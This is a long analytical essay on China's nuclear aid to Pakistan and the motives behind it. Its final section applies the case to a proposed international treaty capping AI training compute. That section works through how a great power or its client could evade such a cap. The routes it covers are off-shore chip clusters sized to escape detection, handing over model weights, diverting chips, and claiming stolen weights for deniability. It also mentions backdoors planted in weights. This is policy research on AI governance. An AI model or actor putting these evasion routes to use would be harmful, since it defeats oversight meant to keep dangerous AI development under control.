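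The Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission (PAEC) runs the power stations and also works on weapons, so its engineers could move between the two. Skills in reactor physics, welding and radiation protection are useful at both Chashma and Khushab. However, PAEC's first Khushab reactor was running two years before Chashma 1 produced electricity, so PAEC had already learned to build a plutonium reactor. Chinese training may have helped with the later Khushab units, but no published source documents a transfer of staff, and the power stations also take skilled people away from military work. The head of the Strategic Plans Division, the military body that manages the nuclear arsenal, was among the guests when construction of Chashma 5 began. The division is also responsible for security at nuclear sites, which is enough to explain the invitation.

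According to a Carnegie paper that Joshi cites, the cost of Chashma 3 and 4 was about $1.9 billion, and China offered soft loans for up to 82 per cent of that, or nearly $1.6 billion. If the interest rate on the full amount was three percentage points lower than Pakistan would have paid elsewhere, the loans saved it about $47 million in the first year. The government could have spent that on weapons or anything else, but it had to take on the debt to get the saving, and it would probably not have built the reactors without the loans. The subsidy made the electricity cheaper, and there is no sign that it paid for bombs.

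The diversion of goods is a more serious concern than any of these. A civilian project gives Pakistani buyers a respectable reason to order pumps, valves and instruments, some of which could end up at an uninspected plant. The special furnace of 1996 was reportedly meant for such a plant, and CNNC's trading arm arranged that deal while CNNC was building Chashma 1. This risk is a reason to watch the trade closely, but it exists with any large reactor contract in a country with a separate weapons programme.

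Full-scope safeguards were also meant to make countries choose between nuclear weapons and nuclear trade. China's sales spared Pakistan that choice. In a planning document for Chashma 3 and 4, quoted in the IDSA paper, PAEC wrote that the project would help to "unshackle" Pakistan from the NSG's embargo and prompt other suppliers to follow. None has, and China remains Pakistan's only supplier of reactors. The public evidence suggests that the inspected reactors have made little difference to the weapons programme itself.

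The reactors have made a difference to Pakistan's electricity supply. In 2010 Pakistan had less than 20,000 MW of generating capacity, frequent power cuts and a million new connections a year. The Carnegie analysts calculated that Chashma 3 and 4 would fill only about a fifth of the shortage, and Hibbs thought that Pakistan had quicker remedies. The contribution has grown with the two large Karachi units, and the economic argument that Wu Chengjiang made in 1992 looks better now than it did then. The chairman of PAEC said in November 2026 that nuclear plants made up 8.6 per cent of the country's capacity and produced about 16.6 per cent of its electricity, according to Gulf News' *Chashma-5 reaches major construction milestone ahead of schedule with Chinese support*.

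### Chashma 5

Pakistan's regulator licensed the construction of Chashma 5 at the end of 2024, and workers poured the first concrete on 30 December. Published costs differ. The $5 billion figure comes from a headline carried with Business Recorder's *1,200MW electricity*. The newspaper's report of the ceremony gives no cost breakdown or terms for a Chinese loan. At $5 billion, the plant would cost about $4,200 per kilowatt.

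In March 2026 the IAEA's Board of Governors approved an item-specific safeguards agreement for the reactor. The board approves safeguards for a plant and does not rule on whether the supplier should have sold it. Geo News' *IAEA endorses Chashma Unit-5 safeguards, underscores Pakistan's nuclear safety record* quotes Pakistan's foreign ministry as saying that the vote was unanimous and reflected international confidence in the country's "adherence to global non-proliferation". The claim about confidence overstates what the board decided, because a government that objected to the sale would still want inspectors at the reactor and so had reason to vote for the agreement. For the same reason the board approved the agreement for Chashma 3 and 4 without objection in March 2011, the month in which Blake called those reactors inconsistent with China's commitments.

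The NSG's own history, which its chairman sent to the IAEA in April 2026, a month after the board's vote, covers the Indian exemption in detail but does not mention the Chinese reactors in Pakistan. The group keeps its meetings confidential, so some of its 48 members may have complained in private, but any complaints have not slowed the work. Engineers lowered the dome onto the containment building on 10 November 2026, ahead of schedule, and Daily Pakistan reported that the prime minister and the army chief attended with senior Chinese officials. Pakistan plans to start the reactor in September 2030. That would bring its nuclear capacity to about 4,730 MW, a little over half of the 8,800 MW target for 2030 that it set in 2005.

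## Why a great power arms a client

Over five decades China has supplied Pakistan with a warhead design, weapon-grade uranium, missiles, centrifuge magnets and power reactors, and no single motive accounts for all of them. Scholars and officials have suggested five. China may have armed Pakistan to keep India occupied, traded nuclear help for centrifuge technology, or needed the money. Its state firms may have sold goods without the leadership's approval. Chinese leaders may also have believed that other countries had as much right to the bomb as China did.

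Each motive should leave a different pattern in the timing, price and content of the aid, and in the point at which it stops.

| Motive | When aid should come | What the client should pay | What the patron should send | When aid should stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a shared enemy | When the enemy gains strength or the client loses it | Little or nothing | Whatever worries the enemy most, warheads included | When the client can deter the enemy alone, or the aid drives the enemy towards a stronger ally |
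| Barter for technology | When the client has something the patron lacks | Technology in return | Goods of similar value to what comes back | When the patron has mastered the technology |
| Export earnings | When the patron is short of hard currency | The market price | Anything a buyer will pay for | When a richer customer objects |
| Weak control over firms | When firms gain freedom to trade | Whatever suits the firm | Parts and dual-use equipment | When the state enforces its export laws |
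| Belief in others' right to the bomb | For as long as the belief lasts | No particular price | Help to many countries, friendly or not | When the doctrine changes |

In *Chinese-Pakistani Nuclear/Missile Ties and Balance of Power Politics* (2003), T. V. Paul, a political scientist at McGill University, argues that China helped Pakistan in order to balance against India and confine its power to South Asia. As long as India had to compete with Pakistan, other governments would pair it with its smaller neighbour rather than with China. A strong Pakistan also meant that India had to prepare for war on two fronts. Paul cites the China scholar Alastair Iain Johnston, who concluded from Chinese sources that the main motive for arming Pakistan was to "help divert Indian military resources away from China". This evidence is secondhand, but it is closer to Chinese thinking than most of the evidence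 about motive.

Almost any Chinese help to Pakistan fits the explanation that China was balancing against India, so the help alone is weak evidence for it. Testing it requires checking whether China gave similar help to countries that had no quarrel with India, and whether its help to Pakistan fell when relations between China and India improved.

### Kroenig's theory of nuclear suppliers

Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, turned the balancing argument into a general theory. In the journal article *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) used new data on nuclear transfers and found that suppliers' strategic position mattered most in determining who helped whom. He found no support for economic explanations.

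Kroenig (2010), in *Exporting the Bomb*, a talk about his book of the same name, defines a state as powerful relative to another if it could invade the other with ground troops. He argues that such a state loses a good deal when the weaker country acquires nuclear weapons. It can no longer intervene freely, and its threats of force become less credible. A regional crisis may draw it in, and it has to spend diplomatic and intelligence effort on the new arsenal. It also loses influence over allies, because countries with their own bombs need its protection less. A state that could never have invaded loses almost nothing, and it gains if the new bomb constrains a stronger rival.

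From this Kroenig derives three conditions that make a state more likely to give sensitive nuclear help:

- It cannot easily project military power over the recipient.
- It shares an enemy with the recipient.
- It does not depend on a superpower for its security. Superpowers try to stop other suppliers, because the spread of nuclear weapons anywhere limits their freedom to act, and they succeed best with states that rely on their protection.

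In the early 1980s China clearly shared an enemy with Pakistan, had its own nuclear weapons and had no superpower guarantee to lose. The condition about military power is more doubtful. The two countries share a border, and although it runs through very high mountains, the Chinese army had beaten India across similar terrain in 1962. Kroenig could reply that winning a short border war is much easier than occupying a country. But China had no wish to fight Pakistan, so friendship may explain its help just as well as military weakness does. In a rival theory, states oppose the bomb for their enemies and worry much less when a friend gets it. China would help Pakistan under either theory, so this case does not show which one is right.

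The list of transfers appears in a companion article, *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009). He counted help as sensitive if the supplier assisted with the design or construction of weapons, provided a significant quantity of weapon-grade material, or helped to build enrichment or reprocessing plants. He left out missiles, uranium mining and power reactors, and required at least two sources for each case. Twelve countries received such help for the first time between 1958 and 1997. France supplied five of them, China three, Pakistan three, and the Soviet Union, Italy and West Germany one each. These add up to fourteen because two countries had two suppliers.

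Some of these pairings look commercial. In the 1970s France helped Japan, Pakistan and Taiwan with reprocessing, and in 1980 it helped Egypt, although it had once armed Israel against Egypt. Besides Pakistan, China's clients were Iran and Algeria, and it is hard to name an enemy that China shared with Algeria. Paul suggests that China wanted influence in the Middle East and leverage against the United States there. Kroenig's finding concerns what makes help more likely across all states, so a few commercial deals do not refute it, but they do mean that one cannot assume his theory explains any particular case.

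The theory also depends on how Kroenig classified Pakistan's own exports. He counts A.Q. Khan's dealings with Iran, Libya and North Korea as state-sponsored "according to any reasonable definition of the term". Khan gave conflicting accounts of whether the state was involved. If he acted alone, three of the fourteen pairings disappear, including the one in which Libya received the Chinese warhead design.

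Undiscovered transfers and refused requests are harder to count. Kroenig thinks secret transfers generally become known within a few years. China's gift of uranium only partly supports this, because American officials knew of it in the 1980s but the public had no account from a named witness until 2009.

Kroenig also tested whether sensitive nuclear help made countries more likely to get the bomb. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, and three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received such help. After he allowed for wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances, countries that had received it were about eight times as likely to get the bomb in any given year as those that had not. The result held when he dropped any one of the three countries from the data, but lost its statistical significance when he dropped any two. This weakness is in the evidence on the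 effects of nuclear help, but the data on the motives for it are also thin.

### Fuhrmann and the case of peaceful aid

Kroenig's theory does not cover power reactors, the main nuclear goods China has openly supplied to Pakistan since 2004. Matthew Fuhrmann, another American political scientist, studied why governments give this kind of help by analysing more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. He concluded that suppliers want to strengthen their allies, to get closer to their enemies' enemies and, if they are democracies, to support other democracies. China's 1986 agreement with Pakistan fits the first two aims.

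Fuhrmann also argued in *Spreading Temptation* that even peaceful help, such as training scientists or supplying power reactors, makes nuclear weapons more likely to spread. He later developed this claim in his book *Atomic Assistance*. According to his dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, civilian cooperation gives a country a nuclear bureaucracy and trained scientists, which make its government more willing to start a weapons programme. The same help makes the programme more likely to succeed.

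Kroenig, by contrast, found that countries that had received foreign help to build a research or power reactor were less likely to acquire the bomb, though the result was statistically significant only in some versions of his model. He suggested that the bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries give up weapons in return for peaceful technology, might be working. The two findings can partly be reconciled, because Fuhrmann counted many kinds of agreement, including training, while Kroenig counted only reactors.

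Kroenig and three other scholars disputed Fuhrmann's conclusion in the journal *International Security*, in an exchange published as *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). The title of a later article, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, states the opposite view. One difficulty for Fuhrmann is that a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to sign civilian agreements, so the wish for weapons may explain the cooperation.

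Pakistan is a poor test of his warning about Chinese reactors, because it exploded its bombs two years before Chashma 1 produced electricity. His argument applies much better to the Canadian reactor at Karachi and the training of Pakistani physicists in the 1960s. It helps explain why Bhutto found scientists ready to work on a weapon in 1972, before China had offered anything.

### Scoring the motives

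Balancing and barter together explain Chinese conduct between 1974 and 1984 well. American analysts dated China's first consent to 1974, the year of India's test and three years after India had split Pakistan in two. No source reports that Pakistan paid money for the weapon-grade uranium or the warhead design. Balancing does not explain the delay of about five years between China's conditional promise in 1976 and the deliveries, but barter explains part of it. When China made the promise, Khan had only just come home with European centrifuge designs, and China later gained a centrifuge plant at Hanzhong from the partnership.

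But barter cannot explain why China gave Pakistan a warhead design and uranium for two bombs in return for centrifuges. China could have offered money, reactor fuel or fighter aircraft, all of which Pakistan wanted. Its choice would have been reckless unless Chinese leaders were content for Pakistan to have the bomb.

The remaining motives are weak explanations for these years. A shortage of hard currency does not explain a loan that became a gift, and no firm could have sold weapon-grade uranium on its own. China's doctrine that other countries might develop the bomb removed one obstacle to helping them, but it did not decide who got help. According to Kroenig, Egypt asked China for sensitive nuclear help after the Soviet Union refused, and China refused too.

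China's motives from 1985 to 1996 are harder to separate. China and India began to repair their relations in 1988, when they set up joint working groups to reduce tension on the border. If China was helping Pakistan only to balance India, that help should have fallen, but China reportedly delivered complete M-11 missiles four years later. Paul answers that China contained and courted India at the same time. That is plausible, and great powers often do both, but few events could then count against the balancing theory.

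Weak government control over exporters explains the ring magnet sale better than it explains China's other transfers, because the order was tiny and a trading company handled it. Paul accepts such explanations for rare and isolated sales. He doubts that firms could have kept breaking international commitments for years in one of the most sensitive areas of policy without the central government's knowledge, and the missile deliveries support his view. Money mattered in the sale of the first Chashma reactor, and a Chinese official said his country needed the sale. Barter became less important, especially after China bought centrifuge plants from Russia in the 1990s and had little left to learn from Pakistan's machines.

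Since 2004, commercial and political motives for the reactors have been almost impossible to tell apart. China offered soft loans for most of the cost of Chashma 3 and 4, so it was financing much of its own sale, but the contracts gave its reactor builders work abroad when few other countries were buying from them. Paul noticed an earlier form of this policy, in which China applied non-proliferation norms selectively to strengthen its nuclear industry through exports. Fuhrmann's theory also fits, because Pakistan was both China's ally and an enemy of its enemy, India. The reactors do little to balance India militarily, which China does with conventional arms.

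| Motive | 1974–84 | 1985–96 | Since 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing India | Strong | Strong for missiles, partial for nuclear goods | Partial: supports an ally, adds little to its arsenal |
| Barter for technology | Strong, but does not explain the choice of payment | Weak | None |
| Export earnings | Weak | Partial: Chashma 1 | Partial: an export market, on soft loans |
| Weak control over firms | None | Partial: ring magnets | Strong for private firms' sales, none for reactors |
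| Belief in others' right to the bomb | Partial: permitted the aid | Weak | None |

Balancing against India is the best explanation overall, and the only one that explains why China chose Pakistan over Egypt. But it fits partly because it is compatible with many kinds of aid. An observer who knew only that China wanted to contain India would not have predicted a gift of weapon-grade uranium, since conventional weapons and a promise of protection would have served the same purpose.

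China may have helped Pakistan build a bomb partly because it has been reluctant to promise Pakistan protection. After India's tests in May 1998, a Pakistani delegation went to Beijing hoping for a nuclear guarantee and came away without a public one, according to Paul. Pakistan then tested its own bombs and said that it needed an independent deterrent. A nuclear-armed Pakistan could defend itself, so China did not have to risk a war with India on its behalf. No Chinese document confirms that leaders reasoned this way in 1982, but such reasoning would explain why they gave Pakistan the means to make a bomb as well as aircraft and tanks.

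### Two other patrons

China received nuclear help from the Soviet Union before it helped Pakistan. From 1958 to 1960 the Soviet Union supplied key parts for an enrichment plant at Lanzhou and a reprocessing plant at Jiuquan, and trained Chinese technicians. Kroenig writes that Moscow "loaned" the parts, partly because it feared an American attack on China after the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958 and wanted to strengthen China's deterrent. China tested its first bomb in 1964.

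The Soviet Union and China shared an enemy, the United States, but in other respects Soviet help did not fit Kroenig's theory. The Soviet Union was a superpower whose army could have crossed a long land border into China, so by his reasoning it had a great deal to lose from a Chinese bomb. Soviet leaders seem to have come to agree, because they stopped helping in 1960 as the alliance broke down. By the time Soviet and Chinese troops fought on that border in 1969, China had nuclear weapons.

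France gave Israel a wider range of help. It built a plutonium-producing reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, handed over a weapon design, trained Israeli scientists and let Israelis watch French nuclear tests. Kroenig dates Israel's first weapon to 1967. Both countries regarded Gamal Abdel Nasser's Egypt as an enemy, in France's case because Egypt supported the rebels fighting the French in Algeria. France also could not easily have invaded Israel.

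French help to Israel also doesn't fit the theory neatly. When it began in the late 1950s, France had not yet tested a bomb and depended on an American guarantee through NATO, even though Washington opposed an Israeli bomb. The end of the Algerian war in 1962 removed much of France's quarrel with Egypt, but the help continued until 1965, perhaps because the French had promised to complete the project.

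The Soviet Union, France and China all gave away a good deal of their help. Kroenig notes that suppliers have often provided sensitive technology for little or nothing because they had a strategic interest in the result. The Soviet loan of plant parts resembles China's later loan of uranium, but the Soviet Union and France helped their clients make bomb material, while China supplied the material itself.

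Three cases cannot establish much more than this. Each involves a shared enemy, but so do many pairs of countries that never exchanged nuclear technology, and each fails or only partly meets at least one of Kroenig's conditions. The cases are also not independent, because China had been a Soviet client before it became a patron and knew from experience how useful such help could be. Studying refusals would be more informative than studying another successful transfer. The Soviet refusal of Egypt fits the theory, since a superpower had reason to keep nuclear weapons out of the region, and China had no pressing enemy in common with Egypt. But governments seldom publish the requests they turn down.

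### Why patrons stop

Kroenig's three conditions explain the start of China's aid better than its end. Between 1982 and 1996 India remained a rival, Pakistan was no easier to invade, and China still did not rely on a superpower for its defence. On those conditions alone, China should have kept sending weapon-grade uranium and warhead designs.

Paul argues that Chinese help declined because earlier transfers had given Pakistan a working nuclear force, so it no longer needed much. He also treats American pressure as a partial cause. The dates support him on the gravest transfers. American intelligence thought that China's early help with the weapon had ended in the 1980s, and China did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, so the treaty cannot have caused that change. By about 1986, Pakistan was enriching its own uranium but lacked a good missile, and China supplied missiles and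 later a missile factory.

Pakistan's growing self-sufficiency explains only part of China's restraint, because China could have stopped helping without promising anything. Instead it joined the treaty, made the pledge of May 1996 and issued its first nuclear export laws. China wanted access to foreign nuclear suppliers in return. It could not buy American reactors until its 1985 agreement with Washington took effect in 1998, and its growing nuclear industry needed foreign uranium and engineering help that suppliers could have withheld. Staying outside the rules had done China little harm in the 1970s, when it traded little and wanted nothing from the other great powers, but by the 1990s it would have done much more.

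Membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also changed what China stood to lose. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that the great powers colluded to enforce non-proliferation. An H-Diplo/ISSF review forum (2015) likewise describes the United States and the Soviet Union as colluding to prevent proliferation, and "not out of any noble goal". The older account presents the treaty as a bargain in which nuclear states promised non-nuclear states that they would disarm and share civilian technology.

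Great powers can collude to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Each would like to arm its own friends and stop its rivals from arming theirs, but if they all arm their friends, each ends up facing more nuclear enemies. They are all safer if each restrains its own clients, but only while they trust one another to keep doing so. China was not part of any such arrangement in the 1970s. Restraining Pakistan would have brought it nothing in return, since no great power had stopped India from exploding a nuclear device in 1974.

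In 1992 China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as one of five recognised nuclear powers, and every additional nuclear state would dilute that privilege. Paul quotes the analyst Jonathan Pollack, who thought China saw itself as a "stakeholder" and wanted the nuclear order to remain "a small club". In June 1998 the Chinese foreign minister chaired the Geneva meeting at which the five powers condemned the Indian and Pakistani tests and declared that neither country had the status of a nuclear-weapon state, although China had helped Pakistan build its bomb.

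In 1997 China promised in writing to start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran, but it never offered to end its cooperation with Pakistan. If status had been its main consideration, it should have cut off Pakistan as firmly as any other client. Paul explains such differences by region. China strongly opposed a North Korean bomb, which might have led Japan to build one, and was more tolerant in South Asia, where proliferation hurt its rival. China first gave up the client that mattered less against India, which is some of the best evidence for balancing.

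Collusion depends on reciprocity, which was also weak in South Asia. After the United States secured an exemption for nuclear trade with India in 2008, China had less reason to limit its nuclear help to Pakistan, because restraint now looked one-sided.

Arming Pakistan had drawbacks for China that did not depend on any treaty. Paul reports that Rajiv Gandhi, India's prime minister, began a weapons programme around 1988 in response to Pakistan's progress with Chinese help. A month after the 1998 tests, the Heritage Foundation's *The Strategic Implications of China's Nuclear Aid to Pakistan* argued that China's involvement had contributed to India's decision to test and might lead India to build more weapons than it needed against Pakistan alone. The foundation, a conservative American research group, was critical of Beijing, but India's prime minister at the time had also cited Chinese help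 to Pakistan to justify the tests.

Paul thought in 2003 that China might limit its supplies to Pakistan to keep India from allying with the United States, and that it would court Pakistan more intensely if such an alliance formed anyway. India and the United States have since grown much closer without a formal alliance. China has sold Pakistan more reactors and most of its imported arms, which looks like the more intense courtship Paul described, but no public evidence shows that the Chinese state has resumed supplying warhead designs or bomb material.

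A 2026 Indian Defense News article, *China Rejects Pakistan’s Plea For Nuclear Second-Strike Capability After Babur-3 Failure*, suggests that China set a firm limit on its help. According to the article, Pakistan asked China for help with a sea-based nuclear force, which could survive an attack on Pakistan's bases and strike back, and offered wider access to the port of Gwadar in return. Pakistan's own submarine-launched cruise missile, the Babur-3, had reportedly failed in tests in 2018 and 2020. China supposedly refused because the transfer would amount to proliferation and might violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

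The article credits the story only to "Agencies", names no official, document or original news outlet, and gives no date for the talks. The legal reason given for the refusal is also odd. Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the transfer of nuclear weapons and help in making them, but it does not mention submarines or missiles, and China already sells Pakistan conventional submarines. A refusal would fit balancing, since China might fear a stronger Indian response, but it would fit a concern for status equally well. The story is too poorly sourced to count as evidence for either explanation.

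## How a patron could undermine an international AI agreement

No treaty in force limits how capable an AI system a country may build, but researchers have begun to draft one. Their drafts depend on the United States and China, which have the strongest AI industries. Either could accept a limit and then supply a friendly country that had not signed. An agreement with supply rules and checks on the most capable systems would then have the same weakness that the Non-Proliferation Treaty had in Pakistan's case.

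Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, drafted a treaty of fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want governments to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at all mental tasks, because they think it could kill everyone.

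The draft agreement's main tool is a cap on training, the computation that sets a model's weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone with a copy can run it. Under Article IV, no member could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, the single arithmetic steps a chip performs, and any training above 10²² would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with only the United States and China as members at first. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide limit on compute, the specialised chips and the calculation they perform.

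In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have less confidence in treaties. They expect great powers to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. They also want governments to keep chips and dangerous models away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states.

### What corresponds to warheads, centrifuges and reactors

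China is reported to have given Pakistan both a warhead design and enriched uranium. A copy of an AI model's weights is the nearest equivalent of both, because it comes from something that already works, like the design, and saves the client the longest and most expensive step, like the uranium.

Model weights, however, are much harder to contain than uranium. China had to take the 50 kilograms it gave Pakistan from its own stock, and it could have asked for the metal back. A patron that hands over weights keeps its own copy and can never be sure that the client has returned or deleted every other copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which would fit on a pocket-sized drive or transfer over a gigabit connection in a little over two hours. The client can also run the weights for years and copy them for others, whereas a bomb uses up its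 core.

Other differences between warheads and AI models would make a patron's help less useful. A warhead design from 1966 was still useful fifteen years later, but newer AI models surpass older ones within a year or two. The client would also have to trust the model it received. Pakistani engineers could check a bomb design with calculations and tests with explosives. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI developers could deter thieves by planting hidden backdoors in their weights, or merely by announcing that they had. A cautious client might worry that weights it was given also contained backdoors.

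AI chips correspond to centrifuges, and the machines that make chips correspond to the workshops that make centrifuges. A ring magnet was one small part of a centrifuge, whereas an AI chip is a complete device, but it is also a standard product that thousands of companies buy for ordinary business. An investigator who found 5,000 custom-made ring magnets at Kahuta would have known what they were for, while 5,000 chips in a client state's data centre could be running a bank's software.

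Chips also wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so a client without its own factories has to keep buying them. For this reason Scher and colleagues would restrict chipmaking tools more tightly than chips. They worry that a country could join the agreement, build up a chip industry and then withdraw.

Supervising a data centre would be like inspecting the reactors at Chashma, in that it would not constrain any unsupervised site the client also ran. But diversion would be much easier to hide in a data centre. Inspectors at Chashma would notice missing fuel, whereas chips that serve customers can be switched to training a forbidden model without being moved. Inspectors would therefore have to check what the chips are doing as well as count them.

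Scher and colleagues propose several ways of checking, including measuring power use and network traffic and rerunning the work that operators declare. They point out that training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could allow only slow cables. That would be a stronger control than anything available at Chashma, but only if inspectors are physically present.

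Engineers who move between a supervised site and a secret one would matter more in AI than they did in Pakistan. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability to about a third each year, so a client whose staff learned those methods at the supervised site would need fewer chips at the secret one. Article VIII of their draft agreement accordingly forbids members to fund, host, supervise or teach prohibited research, which is more specific than the Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on assistance "in any way".

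### A client outside the cap

Suppose that China and the United States adopt the cap of 10²⁴ operations, and that one of them then sells 10,000 chips to a client that has not signed. Each chip is of the class of Nvidia's H100, which performs just under 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so the client might get 40 per cent of that:

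10,000 × 0.989 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 5 million seconds, or about 58 days

The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The client would pass the cap within three days and reach GPT-4's scale in 58 days. That would fall to 23 days if the chips run at half their peak speed and use 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but double their speed.

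The table applies the slower assumptions to clusters of different sizes. The prices cover only the chips and are based on Scher and colleagues' figure of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s in 2025. The last column gives their view of whether governments could find such a site.

| Chips | Price | Time to pass the cap of 10²⁴ | Time to reach 2 × 10²⁵ | Finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $3 million | 10 months | 16 years | Quite difficult below this size |
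| 1,000 | $31 million | 29 days | 19 months | Unclear |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 3 days | 58 days | Probably easy |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 7 hours | 6 days | Easy |

Intelligence services could probably find a cluster of 10,000 chips. They may not find a cluster of 1,000, which could still break the cap in a month. Its first models would be modest, since the cap is below the 3 × 10²⁴ operations that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. But as training methods improve, the same amount of computation produces more capable and more dangerous models. If methods go on improving threefold a year, the computation needed for a GPT-4-level model would fall in three years from 2 × 10²⁵ operations to about 7 × 10²³, which is under the cap. The draft would restrict research in member states to stop that progress, but a client outside the agreement could continue it.

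Neither money nor electricity would be much of an obstacle. The 10,000 chips cost $310 million, about a sixth as much as the Chashma 3 and 4 reactors. With their servers and cooling, they would draw roughly 14 megawatts, so Chashma 1 alone could power more than twenty such clusters.

The patron might also want the cluster for itself. China gained a centrifuge plant from its dealings with Pakistan, but it had no need to keep its own bombs there. In AI, a great power that had promised not to train large models at home could place the chips in a client's territory, have its own engineers run them over the internet, and bring the weights back. It would evade the cap while its declared data centres passed every inspection. Scher and colleagues foresee part of this problem and want the research ban to apply when a company in one country employs somebody in a second to run chips in a third.

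If the patron copied its model weights to the client, the client would not have to train its own model. The draft agreement leaves clusters of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored, mainly to spare private owners and because smaller clusters are hard to find. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold the terabyte model with some to spare. The client could run this model on half a million dollars' worth of equipment that inspectors would have no reason to visit. The equipment could serve only a few users at once, but that might be enough to design a weapon or attack a computer network.

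Scher and colleagues accept this gap. They write that limits on running models would need much more intrusive measures, and that the models of August 2025 did not seem able to advance superintelligence much on their own. Models have improved a good deal since then. The draft limits further training of existing models to 10²³ operations, but under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, sixteen chips would reach that limit in about 73 days.

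### Present supplies to friendly states

Great powers already legally sell chips on the scale of this scenario. In May 2025 President Trump and the United Arab Emirates announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. That November the US Commerce Department said it had allowed G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are faster than the H100. The department attached security and reporting conditions, which resemble item-specific safeguards except that the patron sets them and judges whether the buyer has met them.

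These sales are not a breach, because there is no cap. They would become a problem when an agreement came into force, because Washington would want to honour its contracts in the Gulf. China was in that position in 2004, when it relied on the grandfather clause. The United States and China might both ask for such an exemption from an AI agreement at the same time, which would make a generous one more likely.

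Companies in both countries also release model weights that anyone may download and modify. Examples are DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which Scher and colleagues put at about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations. These releases reach every client, including those the company's own government would rather exclude. A Pakistani laboratory can run R1 without a deal with Beijing, so a secret transfer is pointless unless the patron has a much better model that it has not released.

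Pakistan makes no advanced chips, so it would need a foreign supplier. In May 2025 its government set aside 2,000 megawatts of electricity for bitcoin mining and AI data centres, more than a hundred times what the 10,000-chip cluster would use. That is little evidence of who would supply the chips. If Washington refuses, China is the obvious candidate, because it supplies most of Pakistan's arms and all of its recent reactors, and Scher and colleagues note that it has an emerging chip industry. But Chinese companies need chips too, and a patron usually meets its own needs first when supplies are short.

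Some chips move without any government's permission. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips to China and other places. At about $31,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips, half of the scenario's cluster. Hendrycks and colleagues give a similar hypothetical example, in which a company in Singapore buys chips under a valid licence and reroutes them to China. A client can therefore undermine a regime by passing chips on to its patron as well as by receiving them.

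### Whether chips are easier to control than uranium

Very few companies can make an advanced AI chip. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three firms dominate production of the special memory these chips use. Inspectors at a handful of factories could record each chip as it left. Uranium and centrifuges had no such choke point, because many countries mine uranium and Khan copied centrifuge designs in Amsterdam.

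This is the best reason to think that an AI agreement could do better than the nuclear one, and it is strong if the patron has to buy its chips from someone else but weaker if the patron makes them. China's own factories would be the obvious source for a Chinese client, and an inspector in Taiwan would not see that trade. The draft therefore requires monitoring of chip production inside member states, including China, and would stop production at any plant that cannot be monitored. If China accepted that, the agreement would have a real advantage over the nuclear case, in which no outsider inspected the plants that produced China's weapon-grade uranium.

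Better detection would not have prevented the transfers to Pakistan, though. Washington found out about the uranium, the warhead design and the ring magnets, but imposed no lasting penalty on China for any of them. Chip tracking would give governments earlier and firmer evidence, but it would not make them willing to confront a great power whose help they needed on other matters.

Investigators might not even be able to detect that a patron had deliberately given a client a model's weights. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible that companies could protect weights against the most capable states, and propose securing them only against terrorists and insiders. If investigators found an American or Chinese model in a client's data centre, they could easily identify it, because its weights would match the original's. But the patron could say that hackers had stolen it, which would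 be more believable than China's claim that its leaders had not known about the magnets.

### Whether fear would restrain a patron

Scher and colleagues expect great powers to behave differently over superintelligence because it would threaten its owner's friends as much as its enemies. They note that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built bombs despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and argue that the world could survive those failures but not a similar failure over superintelligence. In their view, a single superintelligence built by a country outside the agreement would be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange. A patron that believed this would not give the technology to a client. Kroenig's theory also supports this expectation, since every great power would have something to lose.

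Hendrycks and colleagues make a more modest version of the argument. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear material through the Nunn–Lugar programme, because neither country would gain if the material was lost or stolen. They suggest that if the United States treated advanced chips like fissile material, it could encourage China to do the same.

Nunn–Lugar, however, dealt with theft and neglect, whereas Pakistan received its uranium as a gift from China. A government can guard its stocks against terrorists and still give some to a friendly state. The same strategy paper offers little on this case, because its controls are meant for terrorists and pariahs, not for a client that buys openly from a great power.

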